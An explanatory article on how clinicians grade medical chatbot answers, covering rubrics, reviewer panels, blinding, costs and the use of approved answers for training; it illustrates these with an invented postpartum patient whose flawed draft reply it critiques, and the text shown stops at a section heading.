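# Expert review loops for medical language models: how specialists grade answers, and what happens when approved answers are used for training

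## What is an expert review loop?

An expert review loop is a cycle in which a large language model writes answers, specialists grade or correct them, and developers use the results to train the next version of the model. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Patients now ask these models medical questions, and developers recruit clinicians, who may be physicians, nurses, psychologists or psychiatrists, to check the answers. An approved answer is one that the specialists accept, either as the model wrote it or after correction.

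Expert review loops vary widely in size. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, works with more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. *Interdisciplinary Development and Fine-Tuning of CARDIO, a Large Language Model* (Rullo, Maatouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller loop, in which two experts check the answers of a small model that teaches people with HIV about heart disease.

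### Why exam scores are not enough

Expert review is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to test the model on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each question has one correct letter, so a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM with both multiple-choice questions and expert review. The model chose the right option on 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, beating the previous record by more than 17 percentage points. Clinicians then read its free-text answers to 140 questions of the kind the public asks. They judged 61.9% of the answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. They found important information missing from 47.6% of the model's answers and 11.1% of the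 clinicians' answers, and thought that 29.7% and 5.7%, respectively, could lead to harm.

Flan-PaLM is long out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies. Exam writers do much of the doctor's work in advance. They pick out the relevant facts, put them in clinical language and choose a case with a generally preferred answer, while patients do none of this. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models lose accuracy on multiple-choice cases when the same case is retold in the patient's own words, even though the models are still given the answer options.

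Experts also have to decide what the right answer is. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by Healthcare Brew (2026), ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for patients, failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it. The clinicians' judgements were the standard for scoring the chatbot.

### An invented patient

In an invented case, a woman who gave birth six weeks ago takes sertraline, an antidepressant. Her back hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. She adds that her baby would be better off without her anyway.

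The model's draft, also invented, reads: "Many people can take ibuprofen with sertraline for a few days, but together they raise the risk of bleeding, especially in the stomach. Use the lowest dose that helps, take it with food, and ask your doctor first if you have ever had an ulcer or take a blood thinner. Black stools or vomiting blood need urgent care. Congratulations on your new baby!"

The pharmacology is correct. Sertraline is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) and ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). NSAIDs weaken the protective lining of the stomach. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, take up serotonin and later release it at a wound, which narrows the vessel and helps them clump together. SSRIs block that uptake. Alam, Qasswal and colleagues (2022), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors increase risk of upper gastrointestinal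 bleeding*, pooled ten studies. The odds of bleeding in the upper gut were 75% higher in people who took both kinds of drug than in people who took an NSAID alone (odds ratio 1.75, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 2.33). Most of these patients were decades older than the woman in the example, so the figure may not apply to her. A review that names sertraline, *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, reports a several-fold increase for the combination, probably because it compares people who take both drugs with people who take neither.

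The draft is accurate, but it is a bad answer because it passes over a remark that may be a sign of suicidal thinking. A clinician would want it to ask her directly whether she has thoughts of ending her life, and to guide her towards help the same day. The draft fails on appropriateness, which is separate from accuracy and means whether an answer suits the person and situation, including urgency, referral and limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk among the company's goals, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress.

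Empathy is another separate matter. The draft is friendly, but its cheerful last line would probably hurt her. If the model wrote instead that the first weeks are exhausting and that she sounds worn out, the answer would be kinder but would leave her just as alone with the thought. A bare crisis-line number pasted under the drug advice would refer her to help without showing that anyone had taken in what she wrote.

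A chatbot can score well on accuracy and still give some unsafe answers. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* compared six chatbots' answers about a diabetic eye disease. All six had the same high median accuracy score, but 6% to 14% of each one's answers were not rated safe, for reasons including delayed referral and poor handling of urgent symptoms.

### The five steps

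A loop begins with collecting questions, and reviewers can only catch failures that those questions provoke. If the invented woman's message had reached them as a bare query about two drugs, they would have passed the draft. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, gathered 625 mental health cases in Bangla from Facebook posts, a Bangladeshi television programme and student questionnaires. Questions that patients have typed into chatbots would be better still, but *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that as of 2025 no company had released any, even in anonymous form. The questions in that study all had correct grammar and punctuation, which can't be expected of a frightened patient.

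Next, the model answers the question. Developers usually collect several answers, either by allowing some randomness in one model's output or by putting the question to several models. Faria and colleagues used three commercial models. Reviewers can then compare answers as well as score them.

Specialists then grade or correct the answers. OpenAI's mental health work in 2025 drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom rated the safety of answers while others wrote ideal ones. Editing falls between the two, and an edit can reflect a doctor's taste as well as medical judgment. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors found model drafts mostly accurate and complete but too long and too much like a textbook, and one doctor reworded answers that needed little correction so that they would sound more natural to the patient. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which draws on clinicians' edits to model-written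 summaries of hospital stays, has rules for separating changes in wording from changes in content. It keeps the model's wording when both versions have the same content, adds the specific dose or date when the clinician gives one that the model left vague, and uses the clinician's version when the two conflict.

The fourth step is to select which answers to keep. Faria and colleagues had another language model, Grok 4, score each answer from 1 to 5 on emotional sensitivity, cultural appropriateness, linguistic clarity and ethical soundness. They accepted answers that averaged 4 or more, revised those that averaged from 2.5 up to 4, and rejected anything lower and tried again. Two licensed psychologists then checked the accepted answers and supervised the revisions. Their check matters because an answer can have a high average despite a low score on one criterion. If the draft to the invented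 patient scored 2 for emotional sensitivity, 5 for cultural appropriateness, 5 for clarity and 4 for ethical soundness, it would average exactly 4 and be accepted.

Last, developers train the model on the answers they have kept and start again. Faria and colleagues stopped before this step and kept the answers as a collection for research. Rullo and colleagues repeated the loop. Each time they updated CARDIO, the two experts reviewed a new batch of answers, and the team planned to continue until the model's answers consistently matched what the experts expected. On a five-point scale of agreement with expert-written sample answers, the model's score rose from 4.16 to 5. Patients had not yet tried it. Repetition also makes the process slow, since people cannot quickly redo a manual review every time a developer changes the model.

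### How a review becomes training

The most direct way to train a model on approved answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which the model learns to reproduce chosen answers. The software gives the model a question and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the chosen answer more probable. Nazar, in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, calls this instruction fine-tuning and reserves "supervised fine-tuning" for an earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of medical text.

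A few good examples can improve a model's answers considerably. For Med-PaLM, the medical version of Flan-PaLM, five clinicians wrote model answers and discarded those they thought were poor examples, which left 65. Singhal and colleagues then used a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed in front of each question. The share of answers in line with scientific consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, and the share that might lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.9%. The share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%, perhaps because the new answers were longer and so had more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences deserve little weight.

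Reviewers can choose between answers instead of writing anything. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and training pushes the model towards the better one. When a reviewer edits a draft, the edit can supply a pair without extra work, with the corrected text as the better answer and the draft as the worse. However, a pair does not record why one answer was better.

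Pairs and grades can also train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict what score reviewers would give. The main model then writes large numbers of answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it lets a limited number of expert judgements guide the scoring of far more answers than the experts could read. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) includes a clinical reward model. On 521 questions, three clinicians compared a small model's reasoning before and after training, without knowing which was which. Clarity improved on 64% of the questions. Clinical errors decreased on 49% but increased on about 22%. Where both versions had reached a wrong final answer, the clinicians still scored the trained version's reasoning somewhat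 higher, a difference that marking only the final answer would miss.

Experts can check the results without supplying the reward. CARDIO based its reinforcement learning reward on reading level and the avoidance of technical language, and experts then checked the results.

A rubric is a written set of separate criteria that a reviewer or an automated grader (a language model that scores answers in place of a human) uses to mark an answer. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's public test, in which physicians wrote a separate checklist for each of 5,000 conversations. According to the technology site TechRound, the checklists hold 48,562 criteria in all, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, and a language model marks the answers. A rubric for the invented patient might give 5 points for mentioning the bleeding risk, 10 for asking directly about suicidal thoughts and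 8 for urging her to get help today. The draft would earn 5 of those 23 points.

Whatever the route, it matters who wrote the training text, because repeated training on self-generated data can end in model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Self-generated data is text written by the model being trained or by an earlier version of it, including drafts that reviewers approve unchanged. The 65 Med-PaLM examples were not self-generated, since clinicians wrote them. The training set of AlpaCare, a medical model that Nazar describes, was not self-generated either, since a different model, GPT-4, expanded 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000.

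### Testing, filtering and teaching

Developers can use a review in three ways. They can test the model by measuring how good its answers are, without changing it. They can filter its answers, letting only some through to patients or into a dataset. Or they can train the model on the grades and corrections.

Suppose a tired reviewer mistakenly approves the draft reply to the invented patient. If the review is part of a test of 500 answers, the mistake makes the model's score 0.2 percentage points too high, and a second review can correct it. If the review filters answers before patients see them, the draft goes to a woman who may be suicidal. If approved answers are used for training, the model becomes a little more likely to ignore remarks like hers in every later conversation, including those no reviewer will read, and correcting this requires finding the bad example and training again.

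Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how wrong labels affect both testing and training. They examined MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of problems in which a model reads a patient's notes and works out a standard risk score. Earlier language models had helped to produce its answer key, and at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Testing against the faulty key understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. This error affects only the measurement, and anyone with the stored answers can mark them again. Ye and colleagues then trained the same model twice, once on the original answers and once on recomputed ones, and found that wrong labels also made the model itself less accurate. The version trained on the recomputed answers scored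 13.5 points higher on problems that physicians had solved themselves. These calculations have a definite result, and the study did not run a similar experiment on advice to patients, where a wrong grade is much harder to spot.

The jobs of training and evaluating a model also overlap. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI executives say the company's physician network helps train and evaluate its health features. This is efficient, but if the people who train a model and the people who test it miss the same kind of error, the test will not reveal that error.

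Teaching is both attractive and risky because its effects spread beyond the answers that anyone reviewed. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) measures this spread in a system that turns corrections into stored rules instead of retraining the model. The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. Its score on the new questions, which counts both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on one group of 17 questions about a class of cancer drugs, it fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system misapplied a rule it had learned from a neighbouring group of questions. Bad grading did not cause the drop, since the corrections came from the reference answers.

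## Who reviews the answers, and how is a review carried out?

Most reviewers are clinicians from a single specialty, working in small panels. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) examined 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged answers from language models. In 51 of them, all the reviewers were clinicians from one specialty. Five studies used clinicians from several specialties, nine mixed clinicians with other people such as patients or students, three used no clinicians, and three did not describe their reviewers clearly. Of the 68 studies for which Yang and colleagues give panel sizes, 47 had five reviewers or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. They left out studies that mainly aimed to develop or improve a model, so these counts describe testing, and developers may recruit differently when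 they want training data.

### What different reviewers can judge

A single-specialty panel can miss problems outside its field. A gastroenterologist could judge the bleeding advice to the invented woman on sertraline and still overlook her remark about the baby. A psychiatrist could assess both the antidepressant and the suicide risk, but may know less about stomach bleeding. A clinical psychologist could judge whether the answer includes a clear, kind question about suicide, but might miss a wrong dose, because psychologists in most countries do not prescribe. General practitioners see all these problems daily, though they know each in less depth.

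Experience also affects which errors a reviewer finds. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave three doctors the same 140 answers to 70 questions about drugs, half written by physicians and half by ChatGPT. A clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience reported factual errors in 51 answers, a doctor with four years' experience in 28, and a doctor with one year's experience in 36. There was no answer key, so some of the reported errors may be differences of opinion. All three doctors still preferred the physician's answer for at least 68 of the 70 questions. Junior doctors may therefore be able to choose between two very different answers, but be less reliable at certifying that an answer is free of errors. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, which once described an insulin as a painkiller. Newer models probably make subtler mistakes, which would make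 experience matter more.

Reviewers with less training can be stricter. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), three medical students reviewed answers about hospital records. The first-year student, who had not begun clinical training, graded more strictly than the two who had finished their core hospital placements, and this difference caused most of the disagreement among them.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians could mark "abstain" when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, so they would not have to submit guesses that looked like expert grades. They abstained more often on questions they found harder.

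Clinicians can tell whether the dose in an answer is right, which few patients can do, but only patients can report whether they understood the answer and felt respected by it. Even so, Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians judged how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to a patient.

### Recruiting and preparing the panel

How developers recruit reviewers affects whose standards the grades reflect. For *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Blankson (2026) invited physicians through professional networks, encouraged them to pass the invitation on, and paid them nothing. Of the 52 who took part, 28 had been in practice for less than five years, 14 were surgeons and three were psychiatrists. A panel like this is cheap to assemble, but it may not represent physicians in general.

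Pay depends on the reviewer and on whether the work is paid by the hour or by the answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), general practitioners hired online earned $130 an hour, while pay for part-time staff, including students in medical training, started at just above $18 an hour. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, senior doctors in Rwanda earned about $9.17 per answer graded. Paying per answer makes the budget predictable but encourages reviewers to rush.

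Reviewers need a codebook, a manual that defines each grade and gives examples. Without one, they decide unclear cases by personal habit. Philipp and colleagues' guidelines, for instance, told physicians to mark an answer incorrect if it contained a false statement, left out necessary information, or was too vague to assess. Five of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues examined, however, did not define the qualities they measured. A codebook should also specify whether reviewers grade the whole answer or each sentence.

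A codebook can't cover every answer, so many teams hold a calibration session before grading, in which reviewers practise on examples and discuss their differences. In *LLMEval-Med* (2025), each expert graded a sample alone, then met with the others to resolve differences, and the team refined the guidelines before the main review. Philipp and colleagues chose not to use calibration or discussion, so the physicians made their judgements independently but could interpret the guidelines differently.

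Reviewers trained to grade alike can still all become stricter or more lenient over time. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, had three reviewers practise on ten answers about mouth cancer. The reviewers agreed closely within each round of grading, but between rounds one chatbot's average accuracy score rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5, although the researchers had only removed citations and similar source references from its answers. A developer could easily mistake a shift like that for an improvement from one version of a model to the next. Mixing some old answers into each new batch would help to reveal it.

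### Hiding who wrote the answer

Blinding means hiding the source of an answer from the reviewer. Without it, reviewers who distrust chatbots would mark their answers down, and enthusiasts might mark them up. Researchers usually remove names and telltale phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence". In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, reviewers also weren't told that one answer in each pair came from an AI system. Blankson, by contrast, announced in the invitation that the study compared physicians with AI.

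Length and style can still reveal who wrote an answer. Krichevsky and colleagues removed the telltale phrases, but their three reviewers correctly identified the chatbot's answer for 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 questions. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians'. Length may also affect the grade directly. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists gave an AI answer of about 290 words a median of 5 for comprehensiveness and a human answer of about 55 words a median of 2. They graded only one answer of each kind, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of authorship.

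Researchers can try to make the human and AI answers similar in length. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians who wrote the human answers, but set no word limit for the AI system.

Reviewers can sometimes tell where an answer came from by its quality. Vollmer and colleagues compared models with and without access to a clinical guideline, and removed all citations so that reviewers could not use them as a clue. The reviewers still guessed the source correctly 98.5% of the time, perhaps because the answers written with the guideline were more complete and better grounded in evidence. Editing out that difference would have removed what the reviewers were meant to grade. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave most weight to measures that did not come from the reviewers, such as whether citations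 matched the guideline text supplied to the model.

Blinding seems to work better when every answer comes from a chatbot, such as when a developer compares two versions of a model. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists tried to identify which of three models had written each of 30 answers. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

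Blinding may have failed even when a reviewer identifies the source of the answers far less often than chance would predict. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* compared psychological treatment plans by GPT-5 with plans by experts. One reviewer identified the AI plan in only 1 of 18 pairs, when random guessing would give about nine. That reviewer probably noticed a real difference but attributed it to the wrong author, and so could still have favoured one source throughout.

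### Order, overlap and repeats

Reviewers get tired, and a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one. If everyone reads the answers in the same order, these effects influence the grades of the same answers. Giving each reviewer a different random order spreads the effects across all the answers, although tired reviewers still make mistakes.

Reviewers who recognise a case might also repeat their earlier decision about it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone, and asked physicians what care each patient needed. To avoid this problem, they never showed a physician two versions of the same case.

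Reviewers also need to grade some of the same answers. If each answer has only one reviewer, a low score could mean a bad answer or a strict reviewer. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians grade the answers to 200 questions, and assigned two physicians to each of another 3,600. If those two left any answer without a majority grade, the tenth physician graded that question as well. Not counting these tie-breaks, the plan required 9,200 question reviews, compared with 38,000 if all ten had graded everything. However, if both physicians make the same mistake, the tenth doesn't review the question.

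A reviewer can grade some answers twice, without seeing the earlier grades. This shows how much one person's judgement varies, though a consistent reviewer can still be wrong.

### CLEVER: choosing between two answers

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) describes a review method that combines most of these steps, and uses it to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. Kocaman and the co-authors are affiliated with that company, but the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

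Doctors wrote 500 new cases to avoid any that might have been in the models' training data. Most involved clinical notes or research abstracts, and about a quarter were open medical questions. Three doctors, with 1, 3 and 25 years of clinical experience, then compared the models' answers in shuffled order, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, and for each they could choose either answer, "neutral" or "none". The "none" option matters for training because a reviewer who has to choose between two unsafe answers will turn one of them into an example for the model to follow.

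On summaries of patient records, the doctors preferred the smaller John Snow Labs model for factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. But their agreement on factuality was poor in the cases that all three graded. When they graded the same cases again two weeks later, about 83% of their labels were unchanged. Since each doctor was fairly consistent, the disagreement suggests that they understood factuality differently or knew different things.

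Blinding limited favouritism in the doctors' choices, but the company chose the tasks and criteria. Kocaman acknowledges that the company's models may have done well on conciseness because they were trained to be brief. The paper describes the doctors both as external hires and as employees. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on the models' lead.

### Three specialists and 120 answers

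*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used scores instead of choices to grade answers. The disorder is a rare autoimmune disease that damages the optic nerves and spinal cord. The researchers drew up 20 questions from a Chinese clinical guideline and questions patients had asked online, then put them to six chatbots.

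Two ophthalmologists and a neurologist, all specialists in neuro-ophthalmology, attended a training session and received a manual with examples. The researchers removed the chatbots' names from the answers and standardised the layout. Each specialist then graded all 120 answers alone and in a different random order, with separate scores for accuracy, completeness, readability, safety and humanity. The three specialists gave 1,800 scores in all.

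Chatbots that wrote longer answers generally scored higher for completeness. Average length ranged from about 971 Chinese characters for Claude-4.6-Sonnet, which had the lowest score (3.18 out of 5), to about 2,126 for Qwen-3.5-plus, which had the highest (4.12). The other four chatbots ranked in almost the same order on both measures. Longer answers may well cover more, but Li and colleagues accept that the specialists may have partly mistaken length for completeness. Safety scores were high for all six chatbots, but because the questions were mostly general, the scores are weak evidence of whether a chatbot would send someone with sudden vision loss to hospital.

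Ten patients then asked three of the chatbots their own questions, and clinicians checked the replies before the patients saw them. The patients were most satisfied with Qwen-3.5-plus (4.40 out of 5) and least satisfied with Gemini-3.1-pro (3.55). The specialists had rated Gemini highest for accuracy, though only slightly above Qwen (3.97 against 3.85). Ten patients are too few to show which chatbot is better, but their ratings measured something other than accuracy.

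### The cost of 1,000 answers

If three people grade the same 1,000 answers and each spends four minutes per answer, the work takes 1,000 × 3 × 4 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the $130 an hour that general practitioners earned in *Beyond Majority Vote*.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Hours per reviewer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers grade everything | 200 | 67 | $26,000 |
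| Five reviewers grade everything | 333 | 67 | $43,300 |
| Ten reviewers grade everything | 667 | 67 | $86,700 |
| Ten reviewers share the work, three per answer | 200 | 20 | $26,000 |

When every reviewer grades every answer, each extra reviewer adds 67 hours of work, which helps explain why panels are small. A clinician who reviews for two hours a week would need about 33 weeks to finish, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Ten reviewers sharing the work can finish in ten weeks. A very large panel, such as OpenAI's clinician network or the 160 physicians who reviewed for the medical model SafeMed-R1, can finish even sooner, but sharing the work doesn't reduce the total hours of grading.

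The checks add about 80 hours of reviewer time. Having all ten reviewers, instead of three, grade a common set of 100 answers takes about 47 more hours, a two-hour calibration session takes 20, and having each reviewer grade 20 answers a second time takes 13. This brings the total to 280 hours, or $36,400, which the developer has to pay again for each new version of the model.

Writing the answers would usually take experts much longer than reviewing them. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that specialists took 30 to 120 minutes to answer each of their drug questions, which were more complex than most questions from patients. At that rate, 1,000 answers would take 500 to 2,000 hours.

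## What do ratings of accuracy and appropriateness measure?

A score of 4 out of 5 means little unless the reader knows what question the reviewer was answering. Rating schemes for medical answers share terms such as "accuracy" and "harm", but they define them differently and can put the same fault in different categories.

### Six qualities of one answer

Accuracy measures whether the statements in an answer are correct according to current medical knowledge. This includes how certain the answer sounds, so an answer that presents a possible diagnosis as definite is inaccurate even if the diagnosis later proves correct. The draft reply to the fictional woman taking sertraline is accurate.

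Completeness is whether the answer includes everything important. The draft covers the main risk of taking ibuprofen with sertraline but doesn't mention breastfeeding, which she may well be doing six weeks after a birth. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question and leaves out what the person doesn't need. A reviewer who thinks she only asked about ibuprofen would call the draft relevant, but one who treats her whole message as the question would not, because the draft ignores her remark that the baby would be better off without her.

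Appropriateness, or whether the answer suits this person and situation, is where the draft clearly fails.

Likelihood of harm is the chance that someone who acts on the answer will be hurt, and severity is how bad the injury would be. Taking ibuprofen on an empty stomach might well give her mild indigestion, while stomach bleeding is much less likely but much more serious. Most women who make a remark like hers do not go on to kill themselves, so a reviewer could call harm from the draft unlikely, even though the worst outcome is death. If reviewers were asked only whether the answer is "safe", each would have to decide privately how to weigh likelihood against severity.

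The six qualities also overlap. A reviewer could count the missing question about suicide against completeness, relevance, appropriateness and safety, or could count it against none of them, assuming each time that it belonged under another. A codebook therefore has to specify which ratings an omission like this should lower.

### From Med-PaLM to QUEST

In 2023, clinicians rated several of these qualities separately when they reviewed Med-PaLM's answers. Singhal and colleagues chose the review questions after interviews and focus groups with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India. Reviewers said whether each answer agreed with the scientific consensus, opposed it, or concerned a matter with no clear consensus. They looked for omissions and for content that should not have been there, and rated each omission as of great or little clinical importance. They estimated how likely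 the answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm could be, from none to death. They also checked whether any information would be wrong for a particular group of patients. Five people without medical training judged whether the answer was helpful and addressed the intent of the question.

Asking raters separate questions revealed a weakness in Med-PaLM that one overall score might have hidden. After fine-tuning, its answers matched scientific consensus about as often as clinicians' answers did, and the share that omitted important information fell to 15.3%. But its answers still contained incorrect or inappropriate content far more often than the clinicians' answers, where the rate was 1.4%.

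The harm ratings are weaker evidence. Singhal and colleagues adapted their severity scale from one that American hospitals use to report incidents. Hospital staff know who the patient was and what happened, yet physicians still vary considerably in how severely they rate the harm. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer has to imagine both the patient and the outcome, so Singhal and colleagues describe these ratings as subjective estimates.

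A year later, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted the qualities those studies measured into 17 dimensions under five principles: how good the information is, how well the model understands and reasons, how it expresses itself, whether it is safe, and how much users trust it. The framework is called QUEST, after the initials of the principles' full names. One useful addition to Med-PaLM's questions is currency, or whether an answer reflects the latest knowledge.

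QUEST lists appropriateness only as a concept related to relevance, not as a separate dimension. It puts omission under accuracy, although comprehensiveness is a separate dimension, and it combines likelihood and severity of harm in one dimension. The framework is a good inventory of what researchers had measured, but a team that used only its headings might record the draft's failure as a problem of relevance, as it would an off-topic answer.

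The Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* divided the qualities more finely, into 11 domains that include likelihood of harm, severity of harm, missing information, unnecessary information, and attention to local culture and resources. Reviewers scored each domain from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). Those labels suit clarity better than likelihood of harm, where a reviewer has to remember that a high score means a low risk.

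### HealthBench: a checklist for each conversation

With general headings such as accuracy and appropriateness, each reviewer has to decide what a good answer to a particular question would contain. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians decide this in advance by writing a checklist for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote the checklists and that the median checklist has 11 criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the conversations cover seven themes and that language models generated most of them.

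Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Context awareness is the closest to appropriateness, though a missing referral could equally count against completeness.

A criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, but never zero. Positive weights are for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should not. An automated grader marks each criterion as met or not met. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer has the fault. The score for a conversation is then:

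score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

The invented patient's rubric had three positive criteria, worth 23 points in total. The table adds a negative criterion and scores three answers: the original draft, the same draft with an added line urging her to get help today, and a new answer that responds to her distress but omits the bleeding risk.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft | Draft with added line | New answer |
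|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the bleeding risk | +5 | met | met | not met |
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts | +10 | not met | not met | met |
| Urges her to get help today | +8 | not met | met | met |
| Makes a cheerful comment about the baby | −7 | met | met | not met |
| Points | | −2 | 6 | 18 |
| Score (points ÷ 23) | | −9% | 26% | 78% |

Without the negative criterion, the draft would have scored 22%. A single conversation can therefore score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and each counts equally no matter how many criteria it has. If the draft scored −9% and the model's next answer scored 100%, the average would be about 46%, which would not show that one answer was dangerous.

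Points earned on some criteria can also offset failures on others within a conversation. If the physicians had written ten more criteria about ibuprofen, worth 5 points each, and the draft had met them all, it would have scored 48 out of 73, or 66%, while still ignoring the possible suicide risk.

*ClinConsensus* has a partial remedy. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule. Across 11 models, answers met 60.2% of general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, and 38.8% of criteria about the case's clinical content. In one case of suspected lung inflammation caused by cancer treatment, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, yet the models met 27.6% of the criteria on average. However, no single criterion is compulsory, so an answer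 could meet the threshold without asking about suicide.

The criteria themselves can be wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and found mistakes in the originals. In one conversation, which is close to the invented case, a breastfeeding patient with postpartum depression asks when to take sertraline to feel less groggy. An answer could lose 10 points for recommending a skipped or split dose without advising the patient to consult the psychiatrist, and gain 7 points for the same recommendation. In another conversation, about a patient with severe chest pain, an answer lost 8 points for correctly explaining what to do while waiting for an ambulance. Some rubrics rewarded a piece of advice and also penalised its absence, so one omission counted twice.

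These mistakes seem uncommon. Physicians reviewing the adapted criteria flagged 67 of about 1,000 items, although specialists may have corrected others earlier. Roughly a third of the flagged problems came from HealthBench itself. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%), contradicted 28, and did not cover the subject of 67. A language model did most of this checking, and people verified its work.

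### Scales, checklists and choices

Five-point scales are the most common format in the clinical studies that Yang and colleagues examined. They are quick to use and let reviewers mark an answer as mediocre, but reviewers may differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 clinicians rated 250 items, mostly AI output, on ten qualities, using four-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two reviewers chose the same point 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%.

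Reviewers therefore often agreed on whether an answer was acceptable but differed on how strong a rating to give. Some of the increase in agreement is due to chance, since two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Merging the options also discards the distinction between good and excellent answers, which a developer may want for training.

Grading each criterion as met or not met requires a narrower judgement and shows why an answer lost points. Physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench grading decisions, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that an automated grader matched six experts much better with yes-or-no criteria than with a method based on overall scores, but this doesn't show that people would agree better with each other. Criteria also take a long time to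 write. Physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours on each *ClinConsensus* case, including its reference answer.

In a side-by-side comparison, the reviewer only picks the better of two answers, so no one has to decide what a rating of 4 means. However, this doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, unless reviewers can also reject both, as Kocaman's reviewers could.

### CQA-Eval: whole answers or single sentences?

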